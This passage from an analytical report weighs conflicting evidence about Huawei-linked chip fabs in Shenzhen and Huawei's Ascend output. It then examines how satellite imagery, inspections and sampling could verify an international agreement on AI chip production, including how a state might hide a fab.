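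The images are strong evidence that large industrial buildings went up on the sites in about three years. They are less useful for dating the work. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that builders finished two of the plants in 2024, which a pair of images taken three years apart cannot confirm. An analyst could check this date by looking for the roofs in free Sentinel-2 images.

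It is also uncertain whether all three sites are fabs. The outlets that relayed the story don't mention gas columns, water treatment or scrubbers. One site belongs to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines and came out of a Huawei laboratory. Such a company needs a large cleanroom to assemble and test its machines, even if it makes no chips.

The Financial Times reported that Huawei ran one site itself and would make 7 nm phone and Ascend processors there. It attributed the other two sites to SiCarrier and SwaySure but called Huawei the key player behind all three. Besides the images, the newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites. The published opening does not name these people, and a reporter outside the fence can learn little about a cleanroom.

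Huawei denied any connection with SiCarrier or SwaySure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. The Financial Times maintained that Huawei was helping both companies attract investment and sharing staff and technology with them. The denial, as Asia Business Daily reports it, does not address who runs the third site. But Huawei has also rejected reports that it operates a network of state-backed fabs, according to it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure*.

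Outlets that relayed the Financial Times article disagree about whether the Huawei plant was already running. heise reported that it had started operating. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) put full operation at least a year away, partly because Huawei planned to rely heavily on untested Chinese machines. Asia Business Daily also reported a testing phase and a wait of at least a year. heise probably misread the article, since the Financial Times wrote in its opening that the plant "would" make the chips.

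### Two explanations for the same pictures

According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, the Korean outlet The Elec disputed the most important part of this account, reporting that the plant identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. The Elec's own analysis of satellite images suggested that SwaySure had three fabs, one of them equipped entirely with SiCarrier's machines.

Huawei has influence over the plants in both accounts, but the accounts differ on who operates the disputed one and therefore on what it makes. A Huawei plant would make 7 nm processors, while a SwaySure plant would presumably make DRAM. Processor and DRAM fabs look much the same from above, so the images are consistent with either account.

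The buildings' shared style suggests a common developer, but it is much weaker evidence of who operates them, because the plants may share an owner. According to Tsai and Li, an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen wholly owns SwaySure, PXW, Pensun and another chip company, Pengjin. EqualOcean reports that SwaySure began in 2022 with 5 billion yuan of registered capital, all of it controlled by the city. A city investor could easily hire the same architects and contractors for several plants and then hand the plants to different operators.

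The Financial Times account seems somewhat stronger, because its reporters went to the area and it gives a specific role to each site. Tsai and Li's article attributes 11 fabs to the whole network, but the nine it counts at three other companies and SwaySure's three would make 12. It also lists SwaySure, a memory maker, among the companies capable of processes below 7 nm. These problems make the article's plant-by-plant details less reliable, but they do not show that The Elec was wrong about this building.

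A Chinese environmental record could help decide between the accounts. When a factory is complete, its operator files a report showing that it meets the conditions of its environmental approval. For example, 润西微电子's *华润微电子12吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2023), for a fab in Chongqing, names the operator, street address and product (power devices). It lists a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month and an output of 25,000 a month during the inspection.

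A similar report for the disputed plant in Guanlan would name an operator and specify whether the product was memory or processors. Land and construction permits could confirm who was responsible for the plot, and suppliers' delivery records could show which company received the machines. If the plant makes 7 nm processors, a teardown might eventually find a chip whose structure differs from SMIC's. The Financial Times and The Elec accounts, as other outlets relay them, cite none of this evidence.

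The label on the images has since changed again. In 2026 Xataka's *Huawei está levantando un imperio de semiconductores*, which discusses a rumoured DRAM factory, used the same Planet Labs pictures with a caption describing a plant belonging to "Huawei and SwaySure". An analyst who found only this article could take it as independent support for The Elec.

### What a short distance can prove

Other images from Shenzhen show plants that are suspiciously close together. Patel and colleagues' October 2024 article includes two pictures from the imagery supplier SkyWatch, one of which shows Pengjin building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin is a start-up that works with gallium nitride, a material used in power chips. PXW was on the Entity List at the time but Pengjin was not, so Pengjin could import nearly all the advanced Western machines that PXW could not buy.

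The other picture shows a new Pensun fab next to a SMIC plant, and again only one of the two is on the list. Patel and colleagues treat both cases and the SMIC bridge as part of a scheme to evade sanctions.

Fabs across the street from each other can share partly processed wafers much more easily than fabs across the country, because the wafers are fragile and may need to go back and forth many times. Distance matters less for whole machines, which can go by truck, so a regulator who checked only neighbouring plants would miss much of the risk.

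Companies also have ordinary reasons to build chip plants near each other. Cities often set aside land where the plants can share gas pipelines, water treatment and a strong electricity supply. In Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, for example, TSMC has fabs close to those of its rival UMC. Two adjacent chip plants are therefore much less surprising in Shenzhen than in a random part of China.

The Pengjin case is more suspicious than the Pensun one because Pengjin and PXW reportedly have the same owner, whereas SMIC is a separate company. That conclusion is based mostly on ownership records. Pengjin and PXW have no reported enclosed link, unlike SMIC's two bridged fabs, and the US warning about connected fabs would not apply to a plant just because it was across the street. To show that PXW used Pengjin's machines, investigators would need wafer-tracking records or the serial number of a machine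 sold to Pengjin and later found at PXW.

### The plants by late 2026

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security put ten of the companies on the Entity List because it found they posed a significant risk of helping Huawei develop advanced chip production in China. The ten included SwaySure, SiCarrier and Shenzhen Pengxinxu, which Tsai and Li identify as Pensun under its former name, but not Pengjin. The Bureau's finding supports a link to Huawei, but it does not establish that Huawei owns or operates the plants.

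SwaySure, Pengxinxu and PXW also came under stricter rules that can require a US licence for machines made in other countries. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts 16 organisations in this category. For SwaySure and Pengxinxu, officials would presume denial of licence applications for the most sensitive machines but consider others case by case. In a September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues add that the US routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch equipment makers from US controls.

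Since then the list has become a poorer guide to what US officials believe. Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, a Reuters report from June 2026, says the government had added nobody since October 2025. More than 100 companies, including the memory maker CXMT, had passed an interagency review but were still waiting to be added. In November 2026 the government added Megaspeed, which it suspected of diverting AI processors to China, and six affiliates, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Those additions didn't affect the Shenzhen plants. A verifier shouldn't infer from a company's absence from the list that it has no ties to Huawei.

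Evidence of production in Guanlan is also thin. On the Financial Times timetable, the Huawei plant could have been fully operational from about May 2026. But Reuters reported in March that SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips. In April, in the story carried by Newsmax, it reported that Huawei planned to move some AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. Although Huawei might want Hua Hong's capacity in addition to its own, the two reports make it unlikely that a Huawei fab was already producing 7 nm chips in volume that spring.

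Patel and colleagues were much more optimistic about the plants in September 2025, when they cited reporting that the Huawei fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Nothing in the later reports supports a rise on that scale. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. A fab could still be running test wafers or making a few thousand wafers a month without necessarily ending the shortage.

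In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were working on a DRAM plant in Shenzhen for 300 mm wafers. Other outlets gave a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month, which it-daily attributed to industry sources, though it said nobody had independently confirmed the plans. tbreak traced the details to a single account on X, which Wccftech considered only 55% likely to be right.

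The rumour matters for AI mainly if the plant could make HBM. According to tbreak, the plant would start with a 28 nm DRAM process. In Network World's *Huawei eying possible DRAM market entry*, the memory analyst Jim Handy said that such a process could make ordinary memory at reasonable yields, but he doubted that it could make HBM. He also expected that SwaySure's main difficulty would be getting the machines.

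Published figures for machine purchases suggest that Huawei's network is serious, but they are little help in assessing individual sites. In 2024 Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign machines that year, 27% more than in 2023, with over half going to American suppliers. That implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. In their later article they wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B of tools", which is consistent with that total but suggests that they had revised their estimate or were counting different purchases.

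Neither figure shows where the machines went. Huawei may have installed some in working fabs and, as Patel and colleagues say, taken others apart to copy them. The purchases would also reveal little about the disputed Guanlan plant if it really relies on Chinese machines. SiCarrier is a plausible supplier of those. It has close ties to Huawei and exhibited 13 types of equipment in March 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Reuters reported that SiCarrier was also helping with 7 nm development at Hua Hong, so it could make progress without a fab in Guanlan.

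### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's total output differ even more than accounts of its plants. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues' estimate for 2025 is four times as high, and they call a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

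Huawei and its customers have provided other clues. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes, which are large groups of linked Ascend 910C processors. If each has 384 processors, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does, together they contain more than 384,000. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT at one data center.

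| Source | What the figure covers | Ascend processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kessler, June 2025 | Production capacity in 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Shipments in 2024 | 507,000 |
| The same article | Shipments in 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C |
| The same article | Forecast for 2026, with Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Huawei, September 2026 | 910C processors in all super-nodes so far | At least 384,000, if each has 384 |
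| The Straits Times, September 2026 | DeepSeek's plan for one data center | At least 160,000 |

The super-nodes do not disprove Kessler's figure, because Huawei could have deployed them over more than one year. DeepSeek's plan is evidence of demand, not of existing chips. The main disagreement is over 2025, and processor dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC could explain much of it.

In autumn 2024, teardown specialists found TSMC silicon in a Huawei AI chip, according to Quartz's *Taiwan joins the U.S. in blacklisting China's Huawei*. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Since the 910B contains one such die and the 910C contains two, their shipment figures imply a need for about 1.46 million dies for 2025 and between 0.5 million and 0.76 million for 2024, when most of the chips shipped were 910Bs.

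The total for both years is therefore about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if packaging had ruined a quarter of the TSMC dies, the rest would have been nearly enough for every Ascend that Patel and colleagues say Huawei shipped. They also believe that SMIC was making large numbers of dies, but an analyst cannot infer a fab's output from Huawei's sales without knowing how much of the stockpile Huawei had used. For the same reason, rising Ascend sales in 2025 were poor evidence that a plant in Guanlan had started production.

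This may also explain part of the gap between 200,000 and 805,000. Kessler spoke of production capacity, while Patel and colleagues counted shipments, including chips with TSMC dies. If Kessler meant only what Chinese fabs could supply, the two figures measure different things. Even then, they would conflict on SMIC's capacity, because Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

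The next unknown is the share of SMIC's wafers that goes to AI chips. In the earlier yield example, a wafer holds 64 Ascend dies and 30% of them work. At that yield, SMIC would need about 1,700 wafers a month to make 200,000 two-die processors a year, and about 6,300 a month to supply all the dies in Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 shipments. They put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, so these amounts are roughly 4% and 14% of it.

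Huawei needs those wafers for both phone and AI processors. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped over 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since 2023. If each processor measures about 110 square millimetres and 60% of the dies work, making those processors would have taken roughly 7,500 wafers a month. At a 30% yield, the same wafers could supply dies for about 860,000 two-die AI processors a year. How Huawei divides its wafers between phones and AI could therefore affect its AI output more than one additional small fab would.

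Memory causes most of the uncertainty for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and then have only CXMT's limited supply. But by their own numbers, some foreign HBM might have remained. At eight stacks each, the 1.31 million Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 would need at most 10.5 million of the 13 million foreign stacks. The remaining 2.5 million would be enough for another 310,000 processors, which would roughly double their 2026 forecast.

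Other Chinese chip designers may have used those stacks, and some may have been lost in packaging. But the gap is large enough that 250,000 to 300,000 looks more like a cautious lower estimate than a firm limit. SwaySure could change the calculation if it learned to make HBM. Asia Business Daily reports that the company is researching how to stack such memory, but that is still a long way from supplying it in volume.

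### The six questions in Shenzhen

The table applies the six questions from the start to the disputed Guanlan plant, except where it says otherwise.

| Question | Best evidence | Confidence it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the plant exist? | Planet Labs images from 2022 and April 2025 | Very high for large new buildings, moderate for a chip fab |
| How far is it built? | The same images, and reports that construction was nearly complete in May 2025 | High for the buildings, low for the machines inside |
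| Who runs it? | The Financial Times' sources, against those of The Elec | Moderate for Huawei's influence, low for Huawei as operator |
| Is it operating? | The 2025 timetable, and Reuters' later reports on SMIC and Hua Hong | Low for any production, moderate that volume 7 nm production had not begun by spring 2026 |
| What process node does it run? | Unnamed people who told the Financial Times it would make 7 nm chips | Low, since it may be a memory plant |
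| How many AI chips does it make, and for whom? | Estimates of Huawei's total output, which do not separate this plant | Very low for the plant, low for Huawei as a whole |

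## Using satellite images to verify an agreement on chip production

The dispute over who runs the Guanlan plant has lasted partly because no outsider has the right to see its site plan or enter it. An agreement on chip production could require states to declare their fabs and give inspectors the right to enter them. Satellites would help check the declared sites and look for undeclared ones.

### What the main proposals ask for

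Four proposals discuss verification at length, mostly for data centers and the chips inside them. The table lists ideas for fabs separately.

| Proposal | Data centers | Chip fabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baker | Satellites look for undeclared sites and for new construction at declared ones, and inspectors check a sample of chips | Satellites look for secret construction, while inspectors, instruments and supplier records do the rest |
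| Wasil and colleagues | Visible and infrared images reveal hidden sites, and inspectors check chips and logs | The summary says satellites can detect chipmaking, but the method is inspection |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret sites | Monitoring fabs is one way to locate chips before tracking them |
| Baker and colleagues | Satellites supplement monitoring devices, whistleblowers and interviews | Satellites may help track down fabs |

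The proposals differ on how well satellites can find a hidden data center. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of the processors is hard to mask, but they also list ways to evade detection, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Baker and colleagues put satellite images among the methods that are either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around.

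There is less disagreement about fabs, because the proposals give satellites only a small role in checking them. Only one of the ten checks against secret chip production on Baker's list calls for national technical means. Baker and colleagues mention fabs when they discuss AI chips that would block forbidden work. Such chips are useful only if every fab builds in this restriction, so someone has to find the fabs first. Baker and colleagues expect this to take non-technical methods and satellite images, but they don't explain in that passage how an analyst would recognise a fab.

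Newer work also concentrates on data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for finding hidden computing capacity and report that six include satellite surveillance. They also find that most of the measures are slight variants of the same approach, so the count is weaker support for satellite surveillance than it sounds. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal a data center on the seabed. According to the paper, nobody has seriously investigated this question. Hidden fabs deserve a similar study, because a single fab can supply many data centers.

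### Checking a declared fab

The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. States must give the IAEA design information about their nuclear facilities, such as floor plans. Baker explains that inspectors check the plans during and after construction. They look around, measure lengths with simple tools and compare the site with satellite images. Sometimes they use equipment that can detect altered rooms or hidden underground ones. Wasil and colleagues add that the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to plan its inspections.

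The same procedure would suit the hypothetical 28 nm plant. Its declaration would include a site plan, and an analyst would compare each new image with the plan. Most differences would have innocent explanations, so the analyst would use them to tell inspectors where to look.

| Change in the images | Innocent explanation | What inspectors would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A building that is not on the plan | Offices or a warehouse | Whether it has a cleanroom, gas lines or crated machines |
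| A trench from the fab to a neighbouring plant | Water pipes or power cables | Whether people or wafers could pass through |
| An extra row of scrubbers | Spare or replacement units | Which machines they serve |
| An enclosed bridge to another fab | A corridor for staff | Whether it has a wafer track, and the tracking records |

Images are useful here because the state has committed itself to a detailed plan. If a fab's owner has declared nothing, a new building there doesn't contradict any declaration. Baker argues that self-reporting in general forces a state that lies to tell a much more specific lie, which is easier to disprove.

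Inspectors could probably visit every declared advanced fab. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. Monthly visits to all of them would total fewer than 960 a year, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Disrupting production is a bigger worry than the number of visits. In estimating inspection costs, Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without doing so, and he warns that the costs could otherwise be much higher.

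Some visits should still be random, because an inspectorate that went only where the images had changed would never visit a plant whose owner had converted it by changing only the interior.

An agreement could also make the images more useful. Arms control treaties banned states from interfering with the other side's satellites or deliberately concealing things from them. Some also required states to open roofs so that satellites could see the missiles inside. A chip agreement could require a few weeks' notice before builders close the roof of a new fab, so that every party could photograph the cleanroom floor. It would also need a rule about noise screens around outdoor equipment.

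### What inspectors would count inside

Lithography scanners are a good place to start because they are large, few companies make them, and each has a serial number that inspectors can compare with the manufacturer's delivery records. Counting them also gives an upper limit on output, but that limit depends on the node. For the invented plant's 12 scanners, it is 45,000 wafers a month at 28 nm or 22,500 at 7 nm, and the count alone doesn't show which node the plant uses.

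Instruments on the machines, which Baker proposes for measuring production, could narrow this down. They would let inspectors calculate the average number of exposures per wafer, which an analyst cannot get from outside the plant. If the instruments recorded 800,000 exposures in a month and inspectors counted 20,000 finished wafers, the average would be 40, the figure assumed earlier for 28 nm chips. If the same number of exposures had produced 10,000 wafers, the average would be 80, which points to 7 nm.

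A small forbidden line could hide in the average, however. If the plant made 18,000 wafers at 28 nm and 1,000 at 7 nm, it would also use 800,000 exposures, and the average would be about 42. Repeated exposures after ordinary mistakes could explain a difference that small. Inspectors would therefore need to examine some of the wafers themselves. Baker gives a sampling formula for AI chips that also works here:

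   Samples needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

In the formula, p is the desired chance of finding at least one forbidden item and f is the share of items that are forbidden. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that hold up to 25, usually all of one product, so inspectors should sample carriers. If each wafer spends two months in the invented plant, about 40,000 are in progress at any time, in 1,600 carriers. To have a 90% chance of finding a 7 nm line that fills 5% of the carriers, inspectors would have to open 45 of them. For a line that fills 1%, the number rises to 230. (The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive nuclear material.)

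The test on each wafer need not reveal much about the design. Inspectors could check only whether any wiring has a pitch finer than 60 nm, which would be true of a 7 nm chip but not of a 28 nm one. They would have to choose wafers that already have their finest layers, and they might need to cut some open, which would destroy the chips on them. Wasil and colleagues also propose sampling chips midway through production to check for any control mechanisms that an agreement requires. Inspectors could do both tests in one visit.

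Sampling fails if the forbidden wafers are in a room that inspectors never enter. An overhead image can help, even though it shows only the roof. If the building's footprint is 40,000 square metres and the rooms, corridors and walls on one level add up to 35,000, the operator has to account for the other 5,000.

Monitoring the exits of a chip plant would be much harder than monitoring those of a missile plant. Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each kept 30 monitors at missile assembly plants to check every object large enough to hold a banned item. One person can lift a carrier of 25 wafers, which could hold 800 working AI processors, assuming 64 large dies per wafer and a yield of 50%. Guards would therefore have to search every bag and delivery van. A later US-Russian treaty dropped this type of monitoring even for missiles, reportedly because it was expensive and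 not very useful.

### Searching for fabs that nobody declared

Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, of which five are hidden fabs. Analysts examine images of all of them, recognise 90% of the fabs and mistake 2% of the other buildings for fabs. They would flag four or five real fabs and about 200 other buildings, so about 2% of the flags would be correct. The earlier example had the same error rates but a tenth as many buildings, and 18% of its flags were correct.

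The analysts would flag about 200 buildings even if the country had no hidden fabs, so they could not tell from the number of flags whether it had any.

Wasil and colleagues note that New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty, allowed 18 inspections a year. If states accepted the same quota for an agreement on chip production, inspectors would need more than 11 years to visit all 204 buildings.

A second source can shorten the list if it is independent of the images. Suppose supplier records raise suspicion about 80% of hidden fabs and 5% of other buildings, and that their errors don't depend on how a building looks. The table compares these records with thermal images that show heat at 90% of the flagged fabs but also at 60% of the false alarms. The thermal images are not independent, because the display plants and other factories that look like fabs are warm too.

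| Inspectors visit buildings flagged by | Hidden fabs | Other buildings | Share of visits that find a fab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| Ordinary images and thermal images | 4.1 | 120 | 3% |
| Ordinary images and supplier records | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| Ordinary images or supplier records | 4.9 | 690 | 0.7% |

Requiring both images and supplier records leaves about 14 buildings, which fits within one year's quota, but each hidden fab now has a 28% chance of escaping detection. The inspectors would almost certainly find at least one of the five, which might be enough to expose the violation, though they would have only a 19% chance of finding all of them. A country with a single hidden fab would have a 28% chance of keeping it secret.

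All these rates are invented. The order of the checks also affects the cost. Baker recommends starting with a cheap method that raises many false alarms, then using a costly, precise one on whatever it flags. He compares this to testing pooled samples for a disease before testing individual patients. For fabs, free images could rule out most of the 10,000 buildings, sharp images could rule out most of the rest, and inspectors would visit the remaining buildings.

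An agreement could shorten the list further by requiring states to declare every large plant with a cleanroom, including those that make displays and solar cells. If states declared 180 of the 200 false alarms and inspectors confirmed what those plants made, only 20 would remain. A state could still declare a secret fab as a display plant, but inspectors would then have access to the building.

### How nuclear inspectors found secret sites

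Satellite images rarely gave the IAEA its first clue to a secret site. The agency began using them only in the 1990s. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was investigating under special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. Four states are a small sample, and nearly all the cases come from countries that had not accepted the stronger inspection rules now available. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect satellites to do better with fabs, which look more like ordinary factories than reactors do.

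Images have been more useful for testing what a state says about a known location. Iran told the IAEA that there had been no activity at a suspected site during a certain period, which was specific enough to disprove, and the agency replied that commercial satellite images were inconsistent with this. A state that denied building anything at a suspected fab site would run a similar risk, because anyone could check archived images from the period in question.

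Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, shows how long a building's purpose can remain uncertain when the evidence is mostly satellite images. Baker cites it as a building whose size, location, heat, security and equipment were consistent with a uranium enrichment plant. Analysts identified it publicly in 2018, but in 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued that it looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. The case for enrichment became much stronger in 2024, when North Korea published photographs taken inside a centrifuge hall that analysts matched to the building.

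A visit would have settled the matter much sooner. The Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger set of rules, allows inspectors to visit almost any location in a country that accepts it, generally with 24 hours' notice, and to wipe surfaces there for traces of nuclear material. Baker sees no obvious equivalent of this test for AI, but inspectors would hardly need one to identify a fab, because nobody can remove a row of scanners in a day and an inspector would recognise a cleanroom on sight. Staff could, however, remove incriminating wafer carriers in an hour. With a day's notice, inspectors may therefore be able to prove that a hidden fab exists, but not what a declared one is making. At declared nuclear sites, the protocol cuts the notice to two hours or less.

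The state may refuse entry. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify compliance, even without proof of a violation. In practice, Baker says, it appears to save such reports for cases with relatively clear evidence. For ambiguous findings about AI, Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response that starts with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, with temporary pauses and partial penalties coming later. With 200 false alarms for every four or five real finds, penalties based on images alone would fall mostly on innocent factories.

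### What it would cost to hide a fab

A state that wanted to hide a fab would probably build a small one. Suppose the fab processes 1,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At the ratio of wafers to cleanroom area planned for TSMC's Fab 18, it would need about 1,900 square metres of cleanroom. A small line uses space less efficiently because it needs at least one of every type of machine, but even three times that area would fit in an ordinary factory. With 64 dies per wafer and a 50% yield, the line would make 32,000 working processor dies a month, or 384,000 a year.

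That would be a small share of the world's supply, but it could be enough to break an agreement. Baker assumed in his cost estimates that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips. This line could supply that many in about ten days to three months if there were enough packaging capacity and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a frontier fab is too large to hide is therefore more convincing for a big plant than for a small one with old equipment. The 90% detection rate in the example above is also probably too high for a plant this size.

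**Reused buildings.** Reusing a building is likely to be the cheapest way to hide a chip plant, because a former display plant already has most of the utilities. But the owner needs a cover story, and if it claims to make displays, inspectors could ask to see the glass arriving and the finished panels leaving. The old layout may also not suit chipmaking, as TSMC found at the plant it demolished.

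To build an underground fab with a 40,000-square-metre hall 30 m high, builders would have to remove 1.2 million cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up perhaps 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap 10 m high would cover 18 hectares, or about 1,800 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. A 6,000-square-metre hall of the same height would leave a heap of under 3 hectares, which builders could more easily spread out or pass off as mining waste. The fab would also need shafts for air, exhaust, water and heat. Western intelligence discovered Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, built inside a mountain, before Iran declared it in 2009, and centrifuges need far less water and outside air than a fab does.

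**Hidden cooling.** A state could pump a fab's heat into a river or the sea, as Wasil and colleagues suggest for data centers. Removing 100 MW of heat while warming the water by 5°C takes about 4.8 cubic metres of water a second. Many power stations use more, so a fab next to one might go unnoticed. A small production line would need much less. But the state would also have to hide the gas supply, water treatment and exhaust equipment, each at extra cost. Inspectors could also look for roofs where snow never settles, an old method Baker mentions for nuclear sites.

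Spreading work over many sites is a serious problem for verifying limits on data centers, because computers can exchange data over long distances. Chip production is harder to disperse because wafers have to be physically moved between sites. If the 80 lithography passes of a 7 nm wafer alternated between two sites, every wafer would make 79 journeys, each risking contamination and delay. A state could instead split the process once, making the transistors in one building and the wiring in another, or build several small, complete production lines. The second option multiplies the number of sites, and each needs its own machines, utilities and engineers.

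Orders for lithography scanners could attract attention before the building does, because buyers usually place them many months before delivery, when the building may still be unfinished. If the state takes machines from a declared fab instead, inspectors will find gaps in that fab's inventory. This evidence also gets weaker as the plant gets smaller. By the earlier figures, the 1,000-wafer line needs only 80,000 exposures a month, which one scanner could provide. Investigators would be looking for one missing scanner and dozens of less distinctive tools in a country that may own hundreds of scanners.

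Secrecy also depends on the people involved. Baker and colleagues note that a state hiding a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and that other hiding places would probably also require more money and more accomplices. A secret fab needs cleanroom builders, gas suppliers and process engineers, most of whom have worked elsewhere and have former colleagues who might wonder where they went. Suppose 500 people know about the plant and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person reveals it is about 92%. With 50 people it is 22%, though few fabs could run with so small a staff. In practice the chances are not independent, and a state that screens and watches its staff could lower them considerably.

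The same applies to a secret product in a declared fab. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because it leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify claims about chip production. Interviews would be especially useful at the hypothetical 28 nm plant, where inspectors could ask process engineers separately how many exposures a wafer needs.

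Baker and colleagues assume that a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Satellites can therefore be useful even if they never find a secret fab, because a state that fears them may cheat inside a declared fab instead, such as the hypothetical 28 nm plant. An agreement that relied on satellites to deter secret construction would need to spend most of its inspection budget on declared plants like that one.
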